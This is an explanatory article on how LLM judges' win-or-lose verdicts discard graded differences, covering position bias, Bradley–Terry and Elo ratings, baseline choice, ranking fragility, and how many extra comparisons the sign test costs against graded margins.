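# Win-or-lose verdicts from LLM judges: what they lose, and how graded differences can be kept in model rankings

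## What does an automated judge report, and where are gradations discarded?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that assesses the answers of other models. Usually, a researcher gives the judge a question and two answers, and the judge returns a verdict that one answer is better or that the two are tied. Companies and research groups turn thousands of these verdicts into leaderboards, where each model has a single rating, often on the Elo scale used in chess. The verdict records which answer won but not by how much, so a narrow win and a decisive win count the same on the leaderboard.

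LLM judges fill a gap between human assessment and automatic metrics. People can assess open-ended answers well, but they are slow and often need to be paid. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) paid their participants, mostly graduate students, $20 for judging 20 questions. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which score an answer by its similarity to a reference text, are cheap but work badly on questions with no single right wording. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between judgment quality and scale. It defines the LLM judge, which avoids that trade-off, as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing being assessed, C is its context, and ŷ is the verdict. The definition leaves the form of ŷ open, so a verdict can be a letter, a number or a list.

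In the first systematic test of the method, Zheng and colleagues (2023) wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from writing to mathematics, and had both GPT-4 and 58 human experts compare the answers of six models. On the first turn, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with an expert 85% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%, against 33% for random guessing. These figures measure agreement on which answer won, and neither GPT-4 nor the experts reported by how much.

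### Comparing and grading

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three formats for LLM judges. In pairwise judging, the model compares two answers to the same prompt. In pointwise judging, it grades one answer on its own, for instance from 1 to 10. In listwise judging, it ranks several answers at once. The MT-Bench paper includes the first two, which it calls "pairwise comparison" and "single answer grading", but not listwise judging. Its third type is reference-guided grading, which adds a reference solution to the prompt and can be combined with either of the other two.

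Zheng and colleagues saw a trade-off between comparing and grading. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs per question and 55 models make 1,485, while pointwise judging needs only six or 55 grades. But a judge that sees both answers may notice differences it would miss when grading them separately. Comparisons should also be more stable when the judge model is replaced, since absolute scores are likely to shift more. Yet when they converted GPT-4's separate grades into wins and losses, these matched its pairwise verdicts in 97% of the first-turn cases where neither method gave a tie. Grading produced more ties. Listwise judging is rarer, but Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that it is more efficient, because one call to the judge covers many pairs.

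A judge can compare answers or assess each one alone, and either kind of result can be recorded coarsely or finely. All four combinations exist, so the choice is not just between coarse comparisons and fine grades.

| | Coarse record | Graded record |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparative** | A wins, B wins or tie | Five steps from "much better" to "much worse", or two scores given side by side |
| **Absolute** | Pass or fail | A grade from 1 to 10 |

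Comparisons can preserve gradations. Wang and colleagues had judges compare answers on scales of two, three and five steps, and also had them score both answers within one prompt. Switching from comparisons to absolute scores does not by itself preserve gradations. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, describes an example in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of 120 legal tasks, three judge models mark each piece of work as pass or fail on between 44 and 90 criteria, and a judge's marks count towards the headline figure only if every criterion passes. Work that misses one criterion therefore gets the same zero as work that misses them all, so the company publishes a separate near-pass rate to show the difference.

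### From prompt to leaderboard

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) examines a pipeline for ranking models with LLM judges. The prompts and answers come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Each of several judges received about 25,000 pairwise comparisons among 55 models. In each comparison, the judge grades both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria: adherence, helpfulness, factuality, completeness, clarity and fluency. A program subtracts one answer's grades from the other's and averages the six differences to get a score gap. The judge then grades the answers again in the opposite order, and the program averages the two gaps. In the standard version of the pipeline, the program then discards the size of the gap by reducing it to a hard label, 1 if answer A wins, 0 if B wins and 0.5 for a tie,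 and fits the ratings to these labels.

Pipelines of this sort can lose gradations in four places, the first of which is inside the judge. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the software usually keeps only the most probable one. Suppose a judge puts 60% on grade 8 and 40% on grade 9 for one answer, and 60% on grade 8 and 40% on grade 7 for another. The averages are 8.4 and 7.6, but both answers are recorded as 8. Wang and colleagues measured how often such ties occur on RewardBench, a test set of answer pairs in which the better answer is labelled. When GPT-4o graded from 1 to 9, its most probable grades tied on 17% of pairs. On those pairs, the probability-weighted average scored 72%, where a tie scores 50%. The figures for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B were 35% and 69%. Many of these ties therefore came from reading only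 one token, although this does not settle how far a judge's probabilities can be trusted.

A larger loss occurs when two scores become one verdict. An answer that wins 8 to 2 and one that wins 9 to 8 both get the label 1. Kargi and Salinas show that the score gap reflects how far apart the models are. The median gap was about 0.61 points when two models from the top quarter of the human ranking met, and about 1.54 when a top-quarter model met one from the bottom quarter. Many pipelines never produce a gap at all. MT-Bench's default comparison prompt asks for a short explanation followed by one of three codes, for A, B or a tie, and no later analysis can recover a margin from the code alone.

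Another loss is a side effect of correcting for position bias, the tendency of LLM judges to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure this bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed the two answers to several judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65.0% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2% and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0% of cases. This was a hard test because the two answers were very similar. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its verdicts were consistent in 98.8% of cases. Zheng and colleagues proposed two remedies. The cautious one is to run every comparison in both orders and record a win only if the same answer wins both times, and a tie otherwise. The other is to assign the order at random and rely on the bias to cancel out over many comparisons.

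Position bias has shrunk in the strongest judges since then, at least as a net lean towards one slot. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first slot's share of wins strayed from one half, and found 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro against 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. A tiny lean does not guarantee stable verdicts, however. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates position bias from position sensitivity, which is how often verdicts reverse when the order changes. A judge whose reversals favour the first slot half the time and the second slot the other half has no net lean at all, however many reversals there are. Reversals remain common:

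- *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tested eight judges on chatbot answers containing advertising, found that a swap produced errors in 31.40% of judgments on average, and in 24.36% for the best judge.
- On one dataset of long answers in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same slot in both orders, and so contradicted itself, in 55.6% of pairs.
- With mathematical proofs, *FormalRewardBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second.

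A judge can also favour the second slot. On summaries of news articles, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 cases in which Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent responses to the two orders. The model chose the second summary both times in 794 of these cases and the first both times in one. The same model had a net lean of only 0.041 in *Reliability without Validity*, so a rate measured on one kind of material does not reliably predict the rate on another.

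The cautious rule counts each of these reversals as a tie, so ties can be frequent. In *WARP* (2026), a study of generated texts about public opinion, the rule left Claude Sonnet 4 with ties in 46% of comparisons, and Mistral Large 3 with 48% in one setting and 61% in another.

If a judge reverses its verdict when two texts swap places, the pipeline records a tie. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested judges on pairs drawn from 200 school texts that teachers' comparisons had already ordered by difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap in 96% of the pairs furthest apart in difficulty and 66% of the closest pairs. A reversal therefore tends to indicate that two texts are similar in the trait being judged. But recording a tie discards how strong each preference was. If a judge prefers A by 3 points in one presentation order and B by half a point in the other,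 the average gap is 1.25 points in A's favour, but the pipeline records a tie, just as it would if the judge had preferred each text by a tenth of a point.

Wang and colleagues measured this loss by having Llama-3.1-8B compare answers in both orders on a three-step scale (better, equal, worse). Merging the two finished verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7% on RewardBench, while averaging the judge's probabilities over the two orders before choosing a verdict gave 73.1%. This large difference comes from a small judge with heavy position bias. A less biased judge would reverse its verdict less often, so averaging would have fewer cases to correct. Averaging first also raised the mean squared error from 0.240 to 0.265, because it named a winner in doubtful cases where a tie would have been safer.

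Last, many verdicts are combined into one number. The simplest is the win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins, usually counting a tie as half a win. A win rate depends on the opponent and the judge. Kargi and Salinas cite a case from the Arena-Hard leaderboard in which changing the judge lowered Gemini-2.5's win rate from 79.0% to 49.1% and its rank from second to eighth. When models face different opponents, leaderboards generally use a Bradley–Terry or Elo rating, which accounts for opponents' strength.

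GDPval-AA v2.1, which covers 220 professional tasks, is a current example. Artificial Analysis labels the two submissions A and B at random, sends each comparison to one of three judge models, counts ties as half-wins and fits a Bradley–Terry rating to the results. Random order avoids a large number of ties, but the results don't show which verdicts would have been reversed if the submissions had been swapped. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, Muse Wonder Full second with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 1856, each with an interval of about ±26 points. The intervals show how uncertain the ratings are, but not whether a model earned its place with many narrow wins or fewer decisive ones.

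### Ten prompts

An invented example shows how much discarding gradations can matter. Two models, A and B, answer the same ten prompts, and a judge grades every answer from 1 to 10. Assume that the grades are accurate and do not depend on the order of the answers. A is better by 1 point on seven prompts, and B is better by 4 points on the other three. The grades below are one set that fits this description, and only the gaps matter.

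| Prompts | Grade of A | Grade of B | Score gap (A − B) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 7 | +1 | A wins |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | −4 | B wins |

Model A wins seven of the ten comparisons by one point and loses the other three by four points. Its win rate is 70%, but its mean score gap to B is (7 × 1 − 3 × 4) / 10 = −0.5. With the grades in the table, A's mean score is 6.8 and B's is 7.3. A leaderboard built from the verdicts puts A first, and one built from the mean scores puts B first, although both use the same twenty grades and the judge made no mistake.

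## How do Elo and Bradley–Terry turn verdicts into ratings?

In the ten-prompt example, model A won seven comparisons and model B won three. With only two models, the win rate is enough to rank them. Larger leaderboards must account for the strength of each model's opponents, and most do so with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor a single rating, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

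### The Bradley–Terry model

If A has the rating a and B has the rating b, the probability that A wins is

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Adding the same number to every rating leaves the predicted chances of winning unchanged, so each leaderboard chooses its own zero point. Ratings in this form are in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. Leaderboards usually multiply them by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, to put them on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. On this scale, the nine points between first and second place on GDPval-AA v2.1 in late November 2026 would mean a 51.3% chance of winning for the leader.

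To find the ratings, a program searches for the values that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Let y be the hard label of a comparison and p the probability of a win under some trial set of ratings. The log-likelihood adds up one term for each comparison:

L = Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Many leaderboards enter a tie as y = 0.5, a convention that has its own problems. L has a single peak. When a model's rating rises slightly, L changes in proportion to the model's actual wins minus the wins that the ratings predict. At the peak this difference is zero for every model, so the fitted ratings predict the number of wins each model had.

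In the ten-prompt example, this condition is 10p = 7, so p = 0.7. The rating gap is ln(7/3) = 0.85 logits, or about 147 Elo points. L does not include the score gaps, so the rating gap would be the same if B had won its three comparisons by one point or by nine instead of four.

With more than two models, the program has to approach the peak in steps. Zermelo's method, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, works with strengths, s = e^rating. It starts from any positive guess and repeatedly replaces each model's strength with

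s(i) = W(i) / Σ n(i,j) / (s(i) + s(j))

where W(i) is the number of comparisons model i has won, n(i,j) is how often it has met model j, and the sum runs over its opponents. A rearrangement that Mark Newman published in 2023 usually converges much faster. A finite answer exists only if, however one splits the models into two groups, some model in each group has beaten some model in the other. If a model wins every comparison, its rating grows without limit, even if every win was narrow. Adding a small penalty for extreme ratings prevents this.

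The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a similar model in 1927, in which each comparison produces a noisy observation of each competitor's strength and the higher observation wins. Normally distributed noise gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, and noise from a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, gives exactly Bradley–Terry. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually fit data almost equally well, so choosing between them matters little for a leaderboard. The difference between the two observations is a margin, but the fit uses only its sign, so the gap between two models is estimated from how often one beats the other.

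### Elo updates

Arpad Elo's system for chess uses the same win probability but updates the ratings after every game:

R' = R + K(S − E)

R is the old rating and R' the new one. S is the result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the probability of winning implied by the old ratings, so an unexpected win earns more points than an expected one. K sets the size of the step. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual chess values as 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices. Fang and colleagues point out that each update is a small step up the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood, based on a single game.

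Elo's final ratings depend on the order of the games because each update starts from the current ratings. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings and K = 32. A finishes 43 points ahead if its seven wins come before its three losses, and 127 points ahead if the losses come first. A Bradley–Terry fit puts A 147 points ahead in both cases, because L is a sum and doesn't depend on the order of the games.

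Boubdir and colleagues measured this effect by simulating 1,000 games between two models and reshuffling the results. When the better model won at least 60% of games, its rating was stable. When it won 51%, the two ratings kept crossing, and a single ordering could put the weaker model first, especially with a large K. Averaging over at least 100 orderings made the ratings much steadier. But *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) tested up to 1,000 orderings and found that some pairs of models could still change places.

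Elo updates give recent games more influence, which makes sense for chess players because they improve and decline, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't change. *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (LMSYS, 2023) gives this as a reason for moving Chatbot Arena from Elo updates to a Bradley–Terry fit, along with the site's having the full record of votes. The ranking hardly changed, because the site had already been averaging Elo ratings over 1,000 orderings of the votes. The main gain was narrower confidence intervals, since the earlier ones had been too wide. The site, now called Arena, still uses Bradley–Terry. Its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), links to the open-source package Arena-Rank, which Arena says runs all its leaderboards. Many leaderboards still use the name "Elo" even though they no longer use Elo's updates.

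### Opponents and win counts

A Bradley–Terry fit can rank models differently than their win rates do when some have faced harder opponents. Suppose A and B have met 10 times, and A won 7. B has also met a weak model, C, 30 times and won 27, while A and C have never met.

| Model | Comparisons | Wins | Win rate | Elo rating, with B at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 70% | +147 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 75% | 0 |
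| C | 30 | 3 | 10% | −382 |

B has the highest win rate because three quarters of its comparisons were against C. The fit ranks A first because A usually beat B. Multiplying the odds of A beating B by the odds of B beating C gives 7/3 × 9 = 21, so the fit predicts that A would beat C 21 times for each loss.

This correction disappears in a balanced round robin, where every pair of models meets equally often, and the ratings rank the models in the same order as their win totals. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls this result familiar. If A's fitted rating is higher than B's, A has a better predicted chance than B against every other model, and a better than even chance against B, so A has more predicted wins. The fitted ratings make each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins, so A must also have won more comparisons.

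In a balanced round robin, Bradley–Terry puts models on a scale but ranks them in the same order as their win counts. In other schedules, it adjusts those counts for the strength of the opponents. A rating measures how often a model wins, not how good its answers are. For a given schedule, the ratings depend only on how many comparisons each model won in total, not on which opponents it beat.

Many leaderboards with uneven schedules end up close to the balanced case. Chatbot Arena pairs similar models more often because their order is harder to settle. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of drawing that pair. The fit then estimates the ratings that an even schedule would produce, which rank models by their average win rate against all the others.

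### What the model assumes

The Bradley–Terry model places all competitors on a single scale. Each of the 1,485 pairs among 55 models could have its own win probability, but Bradley–Terry describes them all with only 54 free parameters. It can do this because it assumes that preferences are transitive: if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C, and with a higher probability than A beats B or B beats C.

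Real verdicts can break this rule. Suppose each pair of three models meets ten times. A beats B 7–3, B beats C 7–3 and C beats A 7–3. Each model has won ten of its 20 comparisons, so all three get the same rating, and the fit predicts an even contest for every pair, although each pair has a clear favourite. Reversing all three results would leave the ratings unchanged.

The fit can also go wrong without a cycle, because the model requires the rating gaps to add up. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a family of three-player games in which the first player beats both others, yet the fit can put the second player on top. For example, suppose each pair meets 100 times, with these results:

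| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | 55–45 |
| A against C | 55–45 |
| B against C | 95–5 |

A beats both its opponents but has only 110 wins, while B has 140 and C has 50. The fit therefore puts B about 77 Elo points above A and predicts that B will win 61% of their comparisons, although A won 55% of them. B ranks first because of its results against C, the weakest model.

Another assumption is that the rating gap between two models is the same on every prompt. Suppose half the prompts are about coding, where A beats B 95% of the time, and half are about writing, where A wins 45%. A's overall win rate is 70%, so a single fit gives a gap of 147 points. But the gap is about 511 points on coding and −35 on writing, which average to 238. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) lets ratings vary with the prompt and defines a model's overall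 rating as this kind of average. It also offers the Borda score, a model's average win rate against all other models, which doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry formula. The 147-point and 238-point gaps are both valid summaries of different quantities, but neither shows that B is better at writing.

Finally, the likelihood treats comparisons as independent, which is rarely true on a benchmark with fixed prompts. If A answers one prompt poorly, that same answer may lose to 20 rivals, and the fit treats the losses as 20 separate pieces of evidence against A. Confidence intervals that ignore this dependence will usually be too narrow. One way to account for it is to resample whole prompts instead of single verdicts.

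Chiang and colleagues note that the ratings still have a meaning when the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong. As votes accumulate, the fitted ratings approach the ones whose predicted win probabilities are closest to the real ones, and a robust formula for the standard errors can still give valid intervals. These intervals describe the uncertainty in those closest ratings, but not how well the ratings predict the win probability for any particular pair.

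### One fixed baseline

To avoid comparing every pair of models, some automatic benchmarks, including AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, compare each model only with a single baseline, also called an anchor. Using Bradley–Terry ratings instead of win rates then doesn't change the ranking, because each rating is just the log-odds of a win against the baseline.

In the 300 comparisons above, the choice of baseline decides whether A or B ranks first. Against C, B wins 95% of comparisons and A only 55%, so B leads. With B as the baseline, A leads because it wins 55% of their comparisons. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that cycles in a judge's preferences also made rankings highly sensitive to the baseline.

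Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the baseline matters in practice. They had five LLM judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, about 866,000 comparisons in all, to get a full round-robin ranking for each judge. They then used each model in turn as the only baseline and checked how well the resulting ranking matched the full one.

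With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a model from the middle of the ranking. The ranking it produced had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking, with 5 of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest model in the set, at 0.818, or 21 pairs in the wrong order. It beat every rival on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so about two thirds of the comparisons did almost nothing to separate the rivals from one another. Very weak baselines also did badly.

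Win-or-lose verdicts make this problem worse because they distinguish two models on a prompt only if one beats the baseline and the other loses to it. Even a baseline exactly in the middle can separate only about half of all pairs this way. The judges in this experiment used a five-step scale, from a clear loss to a clear win, which can also separate two models that both lost. On that scale, the share of informative cases ranged from 45% with o3 as the baseline to 61% with o3 Mini. Don-Yehiya and colleagues nevertheless reduced the verdicts to wins, losses and ties before computing the rankings, as is standard.

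### How few votes can decide first place

A round robin avoids the problem of a bad baseline, but a rating can still depend on very few verdicts. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of comparisons whose removal would change which model ranks first. Because testing every subset would take far too long, they estimated how much each comparison affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and refitted the Bradley–Terry model. Refitting confirms that each reported change is real, but the method may miss smaller sets whose removal would also change the top model.

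| Data | Judge | Comparisons | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | LLM | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

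On Chatbot Arena, removing two human votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. GPT-4-1106-preview had lost both votes to far weaker models, Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). In the best fit, each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Removing a loss leaves a model's actual wins unchanged but lowers its predicted wins, so its rating has to rise until the two match again. The predicted total falls by half a win if the opponent was an equal but by almost a full win if the opponent was very weak, which is why losses to weak models matter so much.

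Neither LLM judges nor human judges consistently produced more fragile rankings. MT-Bench's rankings held up best with both kinds of judge, which Huang and colleagues attribute partly to its carefully written questions and, for the human rankings, to its expert judges. MT-Bench also has only six models, which may be further apart than the top models in a large arena.

These figures describe the worst case. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the human votes on Chatbot Arena at random, about 575 votes, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, the top model stayed first in all 100. Two votes were enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena because the top two were almost level, so the result is better evidence of a near tie than of a faulty ranking. Confidence intervals give limited protection. Arena also publishes ranks in which models with overlapping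 intervals can share a place, and removing 29 votes was enough to change which models were in first place.

The vote for Vicuna-13B had the same weight in the fit whether it was a reluctant choice between two similar answers or an emphatic one. Huang and colleagues suggest that arenas collect more than a binary choice, for example by asking voters how confident they are.

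## How many more comparisons does a win-or-lose verdict cost?

Leaderboards that record only wins and losses can make up for some of the missing detail by collecting more comparisons. Long before LLM judges existed, statisticians compared two tests for paired differences to work out how many more are needed. The t-test uses the size of every difference, while the sign test counts only how many are positive. With an LLM judge, each difference is the score gap on one prompt, and the share of positive gaps is the win rate.

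This comparison makes sense only if the model with the higher mean score also wins more often, as it does when the gaps are symmetric around their mean. In the ten-prompt example, the model with the higher mean does not win more often, and adding more prompts of the same kind would only confirm that the two measures disagree.

### Signs against margins

Suppose the score gaps between models A and B follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let δ = μ/σ. After n prompts, the standard error of the mean gap is σ/√n, so the mean gap should lie about √n × δ standard errors above zero.

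With signs alone, A wins a prompt with probability Φ(δ), the area under the standard normal curve to the left of δ. The curve's height at its centre is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so for small δ

P(A wins) ≈ 1/2 + δ/√(2π)

In a nearly even contest, a single hard label has a standard deviation of 1/2, so the win rate over n comparisons has a standard error of 1/(2√n). The win rate should therefore lie about √(2/π) × √n × δ ≈ 0.80 × √n × δ standard errors above one half.

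Both results grow with √n, so the sign test needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as many prompts as the t-test to reach the same certainty. Its relative efficiency is therefore 2/π, or about 64%. *Nonparametric E-tests of Symmetry* (Vovk and Wang, 2024) derives the same figure for a newer family of tests and concludes that the sign test wastes every third observation.

With enough prompts, both tests almost always detect any fixed difference, so the derivation uses small differences. The lecture notes *Asymptotic Comparisons of Tests* let the difference shrink as the sample grows and derive a general formula for the efficiency, (2 f(0) σ)², where f(0) is the height of the distribution of gaps at its centre and σ is its standard deviation. For a normal distribution, f(0) = 1/(σ√(2π)), so the efficiency is again 2/π.

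Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a mean gap of 0.2 standard deviations, which corresponds to a win rate of about 58%. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs a result 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the expected result must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. With margins, this takes

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.2)² ≈ 196 prompts

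Multiplying by π/2 and rounding up gives about 309 prompts with signs alone. Using the exact win rate instead of the straight-line approximation gives about 310.

The extra 113 comparisons have to come from new prompts, since judging the same answers again adds no evidence about how the models do on other questions. On a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts, win-or-lose verdicts instead reduce sensitivity. With MT-Bench's 80 questions, the smallest difference a researcher could detect with 80% power is 0.31 standard deviations using margins and 0.39 using signs.

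### What a few more levels preserve

A win-or-lose verdict sorts score gaps into two groups, above and below zero. A scale with more steps sorts them into more groups and loses less information. In 1957, David Cox studied how much information remains after grouping a normally distributed variable in this way. *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power* (Hung and Kshirsagar, 1984) places his work beside similar studies on estimating means and on classification.

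The calculation replaces every gap with the average of its group. If the gaps are normally distributed, the share of their variance that remains equals the share of information kept about a small shift in the mean. With two groups split at zero and a standard deviation of 1, the group averages are ±√(2/π). Their variance is 2/π, so the two-group case has the same 64% efficiency as the sign test.

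Engineers met the same problem when they converted continuous signals to digital ones. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, calculated the boundaries that lose the least variance for a normal signal. Eubank (1982), in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation*, showed that Cox's measure of loss is proportional to the variance within the groups, so Max's figures also apply to Cox's problem.

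| Levels | Best boundaries, in standard deviations | Information retained | Comparisons needed to match 100 exact margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 64% | 157 |
| 3 | ±0.61 | 81% | 123 |
| 4 | 0, ±0.98 | 88% | 113 |
| 5 | ±0.38, ±1.24 | 92% | 109 |
| 10 | 0, ±0.40, ±0.83, ±1.33, ±1.97 | 98% | 102 |

Using three levels instead of two recovers almost half of the loss, while using ten instead of five adds only six percentage points. Gelman and Park's *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third* reports a similar result for regression, where splitting a predictor into three categories instead of two recovers about half of the lost efficiency.

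The boundaries between levels do not have to be exactly optimal. Max also calculated the losses for equally spaced levels, and five of these retain 91.8% of the information, against 92.0% for the best five. But the levels have to be roughly the right width for the gaps that occur. The 81% for three levels assumes that the judge calls a tie whenever the gap is within 0.61 standard deviations of zero, which would happen in 46% of comparisons between two equal models. If the judge called a tie within 1.5 standard deviations, 87% of those comparisons would be ties, and the verdicts would retain only about 50% of the information, less than with no tie option.

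These percentages are upper limits because they assume that the judge places every gap in the correct group. A judge that uses only two of its five steps gains little from the other three. The percentages also assume that the gaps are normally distributed. *Silence is golden, but my measures still see*, a study of outcome scales in medical trials, calculated that two categories retain 75% of the variance of a uniformly distributed outcome and five retain 96%. Yet for uniformly distributed gaps, the formula above gives the sign test an efficiency of only one third. The share of variance retained equals the share of information retained for normal gaps, but not in general.

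### Lopsided pairings

The 64% figure applies when two models are nearly equal. When one is much stronger, most verdicts are predictable and give little information about how much stronger it is. The Bradley–Terry model quantifies this effect.

If the rating gap rises slightly, the log-likelihood of one comparison changes at the rate y − p, the hard label minus the predicted chance of a win. This rate equals 1 − p when the favourite wins, which happens with probability p, and −p when it loses. Its mean is zero, and its mean square is

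p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The mean square is called the Fisher information, and it adds up over independent comparisons. After n comparisons, the standard error of the rating gap is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)) logits. This is the standard formula for logistic regression, which, as Fang and colleagues point out, includes the Bradley–Terry model as a special case.

| Rating gap, in Elo points | Favourite's chance of winning | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 20 Elo points |
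|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 302 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.230 | 327 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.183 | 413 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.083 | 913 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.010 | 7,696 |

A 100-point gap between models raises the number of comparisons needed by less than a tenth, but beyond 400 points the number climbs quickly. This increase matters mainly for measuring the size of the gap. It matters much less for a leaderboard that only has to put models in the right order, because a model that wins 91% of its comparisons is clearly ahead after a few dozen.

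Lopsided pairings can still make a ranking less reliable when they replace closer ones. Suppose A and B are nearly equal and a leaderboard compares them only through C, which is 400 points weaker. Estimating the gap between A and B to a given precision then takes about 12 times as many comparisons as pairing them directly. It would take four times as many even if C were equally strong, and the 400-point gap roughly triples that.

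Margins do not fade in this way. If the spread of the score gaps stays the same and is known, each margin is as informative about a large mean gap as about a small one. Signs become much less informative:

- With a mean gap of one standard deviation, A wins 84% of comparisons and a sign carries 44% of the information in a margin, so a win-or-lose record needs 2.3 times as many comparisons.
- With a mean gap of two standard deviations, A wins 98% and a sign carries 13%, so the record needs 7.6 times as many.

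If the gaps between answers are normally distributed, win-or-lose verdicts require at least 57% more comparisons than graded margins. That minimum applies when two models are closely matched, and the number rises as the models move apart. In practice, a bounded scale limits the advantage of margins, since two answers that both deserve more than a 10 get the same grade.

### When signs are better than means

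The t-test needs fewer comparisons than the sign test when gaps are normally distributed, but the sign test can need fewer under other distributions. In the formula (2 f(0) σ)², f(0) is large when many prompts are close calls, so even a slight improvement by one model turns many losses into wins. The standard deviation σ is large when a few prompts have extreme gaps, which make the mean unstable. The sign test therefore works well when the distribution has both a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails.

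The Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak, is the usual example of one that favors the sign test. If b is its scale, f(0) = 1/(2b) and σ = b√2, so the efficiency is (√2)² = 2, and the sign test needs half as many prompts as the t-test. Among symmetric distributions with a single peak, the sign test's efficiency is lowest for the uniform distribution, at one third. *Asymptotic Comparisons of Tests* points out that with heavy enough tails, the t-test can be worse by any factor.

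The factor of two for Laplace gaps holds only for very small differences. At 0.2 standard deviations, the case worked out above, comparing signs would take about 127 prompts and comparing means about 196, so the advantage of using signs is closer to a factor of 1.5.

Charles Darwin's measurements of maize show how this can happen in real data. Darwin grew 15 matched pairs of plants, one from a cross-fertilised seed and one from a self-fertilised seed, and measured the difference in height. The cross-fertilised plant was taller in 13 pairs, and the average difference over all 15 pairs was about 2.6 inches in its favour. In the other two pairs, the self-fertilised plant was taller by 8.4 and 6 inches. Vovk and Wang report a two-sided p-value of 0.7% for the sign test, against 5.3% for a test by Ronald Fisher that uses the sizes of the differences. Fisher also ran a t-test, which gave nearly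 the same result as his other test. The two large losses inflated the spread and weakened the evidence from the mean, but the sign test counted each as only one loss.

Score gaps could easily look like this. Kargi and Salinas found that most gaps between strong models were under a point, but one failed answer can produce a gap of several points on the same scale. Whether the mean should give that failure so much weight depends on the purpose of the ranking. A user may care more about a real failure than about many narrow wins, but an apparent failure that comes from a judge's misreading is noise.

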